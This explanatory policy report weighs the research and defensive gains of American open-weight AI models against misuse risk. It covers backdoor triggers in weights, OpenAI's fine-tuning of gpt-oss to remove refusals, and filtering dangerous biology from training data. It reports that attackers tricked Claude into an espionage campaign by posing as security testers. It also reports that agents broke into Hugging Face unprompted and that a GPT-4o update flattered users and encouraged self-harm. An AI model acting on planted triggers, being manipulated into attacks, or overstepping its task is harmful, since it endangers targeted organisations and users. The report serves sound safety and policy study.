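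All of this also applies to American models. A dishonest employee could plant a trigger in Llama or gpt-oss, and an outsider could try to plant one by posting text that a developer later collects as training data. Someone could also add a trigger to any model and republish the altered copy. A model's country of origin affects how likely it is that someone had a motive to plant a trigger and whether a victim could sue the developer. An American model may therefore be the safer choice for a sensitive American network, but it needs the same precautions.

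DoorDash told the House committees that it checks model files against their cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats, treats whatever a model proposes as untrusted, and uses several overlapping guardrails. The hashes show that nobody has altered the file since its developer published it, and the formats keep hidden programs out. Neither would reveal a trigger that the developer had trained into the weights, so only treating outputs as untrusted and using guardrails would limit the damage from one. Uren says the committees are vague about the dangers of Chinese models in particular, and notes that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect.

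### Defenders who may not use Chinese models

A federal order bars some defenders from using DeepSeek's models. In the summer of 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. The government published the order in October. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*, the order also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek, exempts national security systems, and lets agencies apply for exceptions.

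Other parts of the government had restricted DeepSeek use earlier. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the Defense Information Systems Agency banned DeepSeek in January 2025, that the Commerce Department later told its staff not to use it, and that Congress restricted its use in intelligence systems.

CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that Mullin's order names no other Chinese developer, so it doesn't by itself stop an agency from running GLM or Kimi. His reasons also apply more to DeepSeek's own service than to its weights. He objected that DeepSeek stores data in China, collects personal information and tracks users, none of which happens when an agency runs a downloaded copy on an isolated network. He also said the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research he cited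 found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

The House committees recommend much broader rules, which would keep all Chinese-developed models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for federal use. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the committees would bar recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on such models. If Congress agreed, a defence contractor or power company that needed to analyse confidential logs in house would have to use an open model from an American developer or one in another permitted country, such as France's Mistral.

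These defenders would gain from an American model even if it were no stronger than the Chinese ones. But how much they would gain depends partly on the government's own rules. If the government allowed isolated copies of Chinese models for low-risk work, defenders would regain some of what they had lost without any new American release.

### What open training data allows

A fully open model lets researchers find out where a behaviour came from. Ai2 publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models, along with copies of the models saved at intervals during training. If a model repeats a false medical claim, a researcher can search the data for documents that contain it. Ai2's OLMoTrace tool does a simple version of this by finding passages in the training data that match the model's output word for word.

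Text searches miss documents that taught the model something in different words. For those, researchers can use gradients. A training step on document z changes the weights by −η∇L(z), where L(z) is the model's error on that document and η is the step size. To a first approximation, the model's error on some reply q then changes by

ΔL(q) ≈ −η ∇L(z) · ∇L(q).

A negative result means that training on the document made the reply more likely. For example, in a model with only two weights, η = 0.01 and ∇L(q) = (1, 1), training on a document with the gradient (2, 1) changes the error by −0.01 × (2 + 1) = −0.03, which makes the reply more likely. Training on one with the gradient (−1, 0.5) changes the error by +0.005, which makes the reply slightly less likely. Researchers can add up these estimates over the saved copies to rank the documents.

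The ranking is only an estimate, because each training step interacts with millions of others. A researcher can test it by training a smaller model without the highest-ranked documents. Someone who has only the final weights, as Vetter and colleagues did, can't do any of this.

Published training data also helps inspectors search for hidden triggers, because they can look for odd phrases that appear repeatedly beside the same unusual behaviour. They still have to trust that the published data is what the developer used, and only an expensive repeat of the training could confirm that.

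DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not known to have published the training data for their main models. The nearest Chinese equivalent to Olmo is probably MAP-Neo, a bilingual model with 7 billion parameters. An international group that included Chinese institutions released it in 2024 with its data, code and checkpoints. The United States is not the only Western source of fully open models. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in 2025, including a version with 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest Olmo 3.

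Fully open American models therefore give researchers training code and data that the popular Chinese models lack, though some of the same experiments could be done on other models. They also add little risk at present, since criminals have little use for the training data and can download a stronger model from China. The code and data could help another company or state build its own model, but much of that knowledge is already public.

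### How much American companies use Chinese models

Much of research and industry already uses strong Chinese models. In the first half of 2026, most papers that relied on a single open model family used a Chinese one. The House committees found the same pattern in business after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure. One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built its main coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash authorised and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

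Figures for the whole economy are rougher. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The true share of AI use could be higher, because OpenRouter's data exclude models that companies run themselves, or lower, because the service attracts customers who want to choose among models. The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

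The committees, both led by Republicans, compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The comparison overstates the danger in some respects. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, and no developer can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. DoorDash said that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

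Dependence on future models is a more serious concern. A company that expects each new version to be cheap and open could end up paying for a licence or getting no new version at all. The committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In a June 2026 report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the related argument that wide use of Chinese models spreads their vulnerabilities and ideology even if nobody in Beijing exploits them.

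Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anysphere's owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, so it has an in-house replacement. Most companies don't, and a comparable American open model would make switching easier for them.

The committees propose a national initiative to support American open models by giving developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, federal customers, and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Access to frontier models could do the most to close the gap with China, because open models could then learn directly from the strongest closed ones. Uren supports the initiative but expects OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby against this access. It would also make new American releases more useful to attackers,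 especially if the resulting models overtook the Chinese ones.

### If Chinese developers publish less

The comparison so far assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided whether to restrict them. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness as well as security and control, and Chinese regulations require equal emphasis on development and security.

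By November there were signs of tighter control. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the Commerce Ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and that "world-leading" language models could face limits on overseas use. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them.

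If this continues, the Chinese models people have already downloaded will keep working but fall further behind the frontier. New American open models would then be worth more to researchers and defenders everywhere, including those free to use Chinese software. An American model with offensive abilities that Chinese developers had started to hold back would also be worth more to criminals.

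## Evidence on misuse of the same models

An American open-weight model that helps researchers and defenders more than the available Chinese models do would also help criminals. This harm is harder to measure than the benefits because criminals don't publish their methods and nobody else sees what they run on their own machines. The best evidence comes from developers' pre-release tests, reports of actual misuse, and a laboratory trial with human participants.

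### What a developer cannot undo

Casper and colleagues use GPT-4o to illustrate the control a developer loses by publishing weights. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with the larger gpt-oss model, which had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking it off Hugging Face would have made new copies harder to find, but every existing copy would have kept working.

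Trained refusals can be removed. Thousands of modified text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to remove its refusals.

A test of an open-weight model as released shows little about what a determined attacker could do with it. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), developers of earlier open models, including Google and Meta, had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace's team at OpenAI instead tested its own model by attacking it.

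### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The team imagined an attacker who understood machine learning, had good training software, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Playing this attacker, it fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's most effective methods and produced three versions:

- One no longer refused requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed the same.
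- One was also trained on specialised biology material and on searching the web for answers.
- One practised on 264 hacking puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, which they used as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model is rated High if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. For biology, the researchers also tested three Chinese open models that were already available: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

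| Test of the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3 | Compared with Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Biology, four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with web search |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points behind | Not compared |
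| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time, misusing its tools or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a private copy of some software might manage that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

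OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them, and that neither fine-tuned version reached the High capability threshold. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not also fine-tune the Chinese models for harm. But the study may understate what gpt-oss could do in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out.

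The conclusion also depended on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and the other two Chinese models came out during the work. If OpenAI had released gpt-oss a few months earlier, it would have looked like a bigger advance. Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by what it adds. If every new open model scored two points higher than the last, ten releases would raise the score by 20 points, though no single release would have seemed important.

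The hacking results are no longer a good guide to open models in general, because the newer open models that AISI tested in July 2026 were much better at hacking tasks.

### What outside reviewers could not check

Three outside parties reviewed the work: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI says it asked them to assess its methods and results rather than repeat the fine-tuning, which takes a lot of computing. They received a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent.

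METR (2025) says its role was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise, or what might happen if a company with more money retrained the model and published the result. METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it registered them.

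METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions did not change.

Outsiders can download gpt-oss and other open models and test how they compare, but they have to trust OpenAI's judgement that gpt-oss fell short of a threshold they have never seen.

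Testing of later American releases is harder to assess. OpenAI said the earlier study also covered its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, published in October 2025, because the company had added no biological or cyber data. It is unclear whether Ai2, Nvidia and Meta subjected Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and Muse Glimmer to comparable attacks before release. The White House's voluntary review reportedly exempts open models, so it would not fill this gap.

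### Observed misuse

The best-documented harm from open weights involves images. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to an assessment that more than 30 countries support, states that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This harm is serious and continuing, but it provides little evidence about the language models that researchers and security teams want.

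The evidence on language models is thinner. Casper and colleagues cite the discovery of open models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. Models without refusals are easy to get, since there are thousands of them, but their number doesn't measure how many people use them for crime. Some users want them for writing fiction, or for the kind of security work that hosted models refused to do for Hugging Face.

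More detailed cases exist for closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was helping a security company with legitimate tests. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September, banned the accounts and warned the victims. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also ran on closed models, although nobody had told them to attack the company. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second full edition of the safety report that AI companies' own analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyber operations.

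It would be a mistake to conclude from these cases that people misuse closed models more. The number of known cases depends on three things:

known cases = actual cases × share that somebody detects × share of those that somebody publishes.

The provider of a closed model can examine prompts, link accounts and look for patterns across customers, but nobody can do that for a model running on a criminal's own machine. Investigators have to rely on what the criminal leaves behind, such as a tool on a victim's computer or logs on a server they manage to search. Even then, they may not know which model was used.

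Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 cases of misuse of closed models and 500 of open ones. If providers detect 30% of the closed-model cases, investigators detect 2% of the open-model cases, and half of all detected cases become public, the public will hear of 15 closed cases and five open ones. Closed models would appear to be misused three times as much as open ones, when open models were actually misused five times as much. With other detection rates, the same public counts could reflect a real difference, so the counts alone cannot show which models are misused more.

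The evidence on abuse images suffers less from this problem because the images themselves circulate, and investigators can find them wherever the model ran.

Detecting misuse also lets a developer stop it. Anthropic cut off the attackers' accounts in the Claude campaign, though only after they had broken into some of their targets. If they had used an open model, the victims would have had to discover the attack themselves, and nobody could have cut off the attackers' access to the model. But a group that loses its accounts can switch to an open model, so a ban hinders it less as open models improve.

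### A biology trial with 153 novices

A high score on a benchmark of virus questions does not show whether a beginner could use the model's answers to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

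The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks used a harmless stand-in and together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

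The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference in the main measure was far from statistically significant, and only the last of the three differences was significant at the 5% level. But AI seemed to help people get further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average.

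The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They were worse at helping people assemble DNA, often suggesting the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out an important effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Even if AI had doubled the rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect the difference.

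Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial also shows little about trained biologists, or about groups whose members can help one another. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials, which the trial provided to participants, and handle a dangerous virus without being caught.

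The trial used closed models with their classifiers off, which made them close to what someone running an open model has. Those models are now more than a year old, and the best open models trail the frontier by only a few months in general ability, so someone can probably now download a model at least as capable as the ones the participants used. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about the open models of early 2026, but much less about later ones.

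### What developers say about newer models

In 2025, developers became less confident that their models would not help people create biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss.

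A company's failure to rule out a danger does not show that the danger exists. Hong's results, which were not yet available at the time, suggest that written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps in practice. Still, the companies decided to release their models largely because of measures such as monitoring and filters, which work only while they host the model. A developer of an equally capable open model could not rely on those measures. It also could not count on others to prepare in time in biology, where defence is much slower than in computer security.

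The developer's only remaining options are to withhold any model that might be dangerous or to make sure the model it publishes never learned the dangerous material.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Most safeguards in open models are added after the main training and are easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which researchers fine-tuned models on fewer than 100 examples to reverse "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge. The knowledge seems to remain in the weights after unlearning.

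O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AISI and Oxford, tried removing the material before training. They built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. It passes any document with fewer than two of them, which is more than 90% of the total.
2. A small language model reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain dangerous material. Those above a threshold are removed.

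The filter took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. In one version, the team skipped the filter's second stage and discarded every document the word search flagged, about 8% of those in the main training stage.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on the dangerous topics, but just as well on general knowledge. They still did poorly on the dangerous topics after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They were more than ten times as resistant to such training as models with the best earlier safeguards.

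O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous text. If h is the model's original activations on such a text and h' is its new ones, the training pushes h · h' towards zero, so the new activations point in an unrelated direction. On ordinary text, the training keeps h' close to h.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
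|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on dangerous topics | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Supplying the missing information in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Both attacks together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The effects of circuit breaking wore off even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles. The effects of filtering survived this fine-tuning, but a filtered model can still use a scientific paper that contains the answer if someone gives it one. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper may not need the model much, though a good model could still explain the paper or combine it with others.

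The team also tried adding text with false information about dangerous biology, hoping to confuse the models. This did not clearly improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

The protection against further training is limited too. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so a patient attacker could run a longer one. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make and contains only fairly harmless material.

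No one has shown that filtering training data works as well in a large modern model. The filtered models were small and deliberately undertrained, and the team tested them only with multiple-choice and similar questions. When OpenAI roughly halved the text in several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had trained on the full amount. But halving is a much weaker measure than removal, because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of filtering matter a great deal and that developers publish too few of them.

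Filtering is also poorly suited to computer security. A model that knows nothing about how attackers exploit software flaws would be safer to publish but much less useful for finding those flaws, and finding them is a main reason for giving defenders open models.

### Keeping dangerous abilities in separate modules

A developer could avoid that choice by training a model whose sensitive abilities it can remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, which the company AE Studio developed with researchers from Anthropic. They add modules to a network and control which parts of it each kind of training text can change, so that each module specialises in a subject. Deleting the virology module should then leave a model that behaves roughly as if it had never trained on virology. Roland and colleagues tested the method on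 virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code.

The main advantage of modules over filtering is cost. To offer five versions of a model with different abilities, a developer can train one model and remove those that each group of users should not have, at a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models.

Roland and colleagues designed the method to give trusted users access to more of a model's capabilities than others get, but it could also work for open releases. A developer could publish the model without its virology and cybersecurity modules and offer the full version to vetted laboratories and security teams through its own service. But defenders who must keep their data in house couldn't use that service, so they would still lack the cybersecurity module, and anyone given a copy of the module could pass it on. The published model would presumably also have the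 same weaknesses as a model trained on filtered data, since an attacker could put the missing information in a prompt or train the model further.

Much of this research depends on open models. O'Brien and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to compile their list of terms, and they published their own models so that others could attack them and study how missing knowledge shows up inside a network. They withheld the text that the filter removed. The experiment required open training data and enough computing power to train several small models, but not the weights of a frontier model.

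## Weighing the gains against the risk that promotion adds

The benefits of open-weight models are hard to weigh against the harm people do with them, because researchers measure the two in different ways. Nobody knows how many interpretability findings are worth one prevented intrusion. But researchers can compare both the benefits and the harms with what would have happened without the release.

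### A test of added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes such a comparison for misuse. It defines marginal risk as the amount by which open models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. It presents a six-step test and applies it to two kinds of misuse.

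| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, search programs for flaws | People alter pictures, often of someone they know |
| 2. Existing risk | Hackers already use fuzzers and other free tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms remove images they know about |
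| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with open models | Many real cases, since fine-tuned models let non-experts target a particular person |
| 5. Ease of defence | Language models improve defenders' tools too | Hard, because the models run on an ordinary laptop or phone |
| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Some misuse will move to platforms that nobody moderates |
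| Result in February 2024 | Low added risk | Considerable added risk |

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The six studies may still be right, but on their own they don't show that open models made the danger worse. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Still, the test doesn't always favour open models, as the result on images shows.

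The result on software flaws is out of date. It relied partly on the lack of known criminal cases, and open models at the time were much worse at hacking than those AISI tested in 2026.

The answer also depends on the baseline. OpenAI, for example, would probably have found more added risk in its study of gpt-oss if it had compared the model with web search alone instead of with other AI models. A tester can compare a release with the world as it is, or with a more restricted release of the same model through an API, though Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the API's safeguards work.

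Kapoor and colleagues say their test can't determine whether a model should be released. It provides no way to weigh added benefits against added risk, leaves out what would be lost by not releasing the model, and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### How NTIA used the test

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, applied the idea to policy a few months later. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had told the department to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) drew on 332 public comments. The agency counted a risk or a benefit as marginal only if it met three conditions:

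1. It is greater for models with public weights than for comparable closed models.
2. It is greater for large general-purpose models than for other technology, such as search engines or models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

Under the third condition, an American model that only matches the best Chinese one adds little benefit and little risk for anyone free to use both. NTIA also said that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

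The agency concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, track how long open models take to match closed ones, set thresholds for action, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

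Part of the difficulty is that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence for withholding an open model may arrive too late. Evidence from closed models can come earlier, because a developer may notice criminals getting useful help from its hosted model months before an open model reaches the same level.

Biden's order asked NTIA about restricting open-weight models, and the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions. That finding doesn't support promoting the models, because the evidence may also be too weak to justify a subsidy.

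### The same test for benefits

Kapoor and colleagues describe five kinds of benefit, including faster science and greater transparency, but they don't apply the six steps to them. The steps are easy to apply to benefits. An analyst would name who would gain and how, ask how much of the work already happens, list the existing substitutes, look for evidence that a release added something, ask how easily someone could supply the same thing another way, and state the assumptions.

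Some well-known examples are then weaker evidence for the benefits of promotion. Hugging Face analyzed its intruders' logs without help from American open models. The interpretability research on Google's Gemma models did use American open models, but it did not depend on promotion.

Two gains are more convincing. Organisations that are not allowed to use Chinese models would benefit from a strong American one for confidential work, and outsiders who want to trace a large model's misbehaviour to its training data have almost no substitute for a fully open model.

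### From one release to the effect of promotion

Promotion matters only when it changes what happens, so its expected effect can be written as

net effect = p × (R + D − M).

Here p is the amount by which promotion raises the probability of a release. If government support raises the probability that a company publishes a model from 60% to 70%, then p is 0.1. R is the release's gain to research, D is its gain to defence, and M is the harm from its misuse, each compared with what would exist without the release.

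For the 2025 releases, p was probably small because the developers had announced or begun their open releases before the Action Plan. The value of p is larger for a project that could not go ahead without a grant.

The terms in brackets determine whether the overall effect is a benefit or a harm, and a small p only makes that effect smaller. Evidence that promotion seldom works therefore reduces the benefit supporters can expect and the harm critics can expect by the same proportion.

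This changes if promotion also affects which models developers release or how they test them. Let V₀ be the value of a release (R + D − M) without promotion and V₁ its value with promotion, and let q₀ and q₁ be the chances of release in each case. Then

net effect = q₁V₁ − q₀V₀.

If q₀ = 0.6 and q₁ = 0.7, as before, and a release is worth +1 without promotion, then promotion that leaves the model unchanged has a net effect of 0.1 × 1 = +0.1. If promotion leads developers to skip a test that would have caught a serious problem, so that the average release is worth −1, the net effect is 0.7 × (−1) − 0.6 × 1 = −1.3. The loss is much larger than the gain because it also falls on releases that would have happened anyway. If promotion instead improves testing and raises V from −1 to +1, the net effect is +1.3.

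The reported exemption of American open models from the White House's review therefore matters. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) reports that developers and the White House could disagree about which closed models are advanced enough to need testing. A developer whose model was close to that line could avoid the question by publishing the weights. There is no sign that anyone has done so, but promotion and testing policy would both encourage developers to publish the weights of the riskiest models, and nobody can reverse that kind of release.

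### How a very small chance can decide the balance

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release brings a research gain of 3 and a defensive gain of 2, and that ordinary misuse such as fraud and petty hacking costs 4. The balance is 3 + 2 − 4 = +1. Now add a chance c that the release leads to a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic, that would not otherwise have happened and would cost 500. The value of the release becomes

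1 − 500c.

This is zero when c = 1/500, or 0.2%.

| Added chance of catastrophe | Value of the release | Effect of promotion if p = 0.1 | Effect of promotion if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +1 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 0.1% | +0.5 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −1.5 | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| 1% | −4 | −0.4 | −2 |

Better evidence about ordinary harm would change the break-even chance of catastrophe, but could not raise it above 1%. That is the break-even chance if ordinary misuse does no harm, which would make the balance before counting catastrophe +5. Even with complete evidence about fraud and petty hacking, a government would still need to know whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.01% or 2%.

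The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't help much in estimating the risk either. If each release carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, the probability of getting through 100 releases without one would be 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. It would take nearly 1,500 releases to bring that probability down to 5%. Lambert and Brand tracked about that many open models on Hugging Face, but most were far weaker than the leading models called for in the Action Plan, so their record is weak evidence about the risk from stronger ones.

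Researchers can run experiments on the steps that lead to a catastrophe. If a is the chance of a catastrophe without the release, and the release multiplies that chance by r, then the added chance is c = a(r − 1). Hong and colleagues estimated that AI helped novices in the laboratory by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If we use their estimate for r and another invented figure, 0.5%, for a, then c is 0.2%, exactly the break-even level. Over the whole range, c runs from slightly below zero to 0.8%. Their trial is the best experiment available, but its results are too uncertain to show whether a release would add more or less risk than the break-even level.

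The calculation also takes r from a trial that compared people who had AI with people who had none, but an attacker without a new American model can still use a Chinese one. The relevant r is therefore the improvement over the Chinese model, which is probably closer to 1. Nobody knows how many people would attempt such an attack, or how many could get the materials.

### How the answer changes with capability

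A model weaker than the best available open model has a c of almost zero, since a serious attacker would use the better one. Once American models are the best open models available, research and defence gain more, but c is no longer negligible. Suppose a much stronger model doubled both gains, to 6 and 4, and left ordinary harm at 4. The balance before catastrophe would rise from +1 to +6, but a c of 1.5% would still make the total negative.

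In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should leave a wider margin of safety by setting lower danger thresholds for open releases than for hosted models, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't take back released weights. They expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power. Five of the framework's contributors work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and three for Z.ai, a leading Chinese publisher of open weights. Z.ai has therefore put its name to the view that openness calls for extra caution, though publishing the framework doesn't show that the company follows it.

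### What different kinds of promotion buy

Governments can support open models in several ways, and who benefits depends a good deal on which they choose. The ratings in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured these effects side by side.

| Form of promotion | Research gain | Defensive gain | Added risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Small | Small | Small, unless weaker testing comes with it |
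| Computing for academics | Large | Small | Very small |
| Funding fully open research models | Large | Small to moderate | Small while the models trail existing open ones |
| Delayed release of older models | Moderate | Moderate | Small if other open models have caught up |
| Release conditional on testing | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Lower than for the same models untested |
| Funded private access | Large for questions about frontier models | Moderate | Very small |

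Endorsement costs almost nothing and probably changes few decisions, but it can do more when aimed at users. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote the adoption of American open models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Helping a hospital install a model that is already public gives it a defensive tool without helping criminals, who can already use the model without the Commerce Department's advice.

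Computing grants have a similar advantage. They let academics experiment on large models that they can download but can't afford to run, so they support more research without requiring another model release. But they don't give researchers training data that developers have kept private, and they do little to help a company under attack.

Funding for fully open models, such as the grant to Ai2's project, pays for the training data and code that other releases lack. A model much larger than Olmo 3 would be useful for research even if it trailed the best Chinese models in hacking and biology, and its developer could leave dangerous biology out of the training data. The risk would grow if the government judged the project by whether it beat Chinese models. The House committees' plan to give open developers lawful access to frontier models for training would also tend to raise the risk, as would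 a contest modelled on DARPA's, which Uren reports as another idea in the plan.

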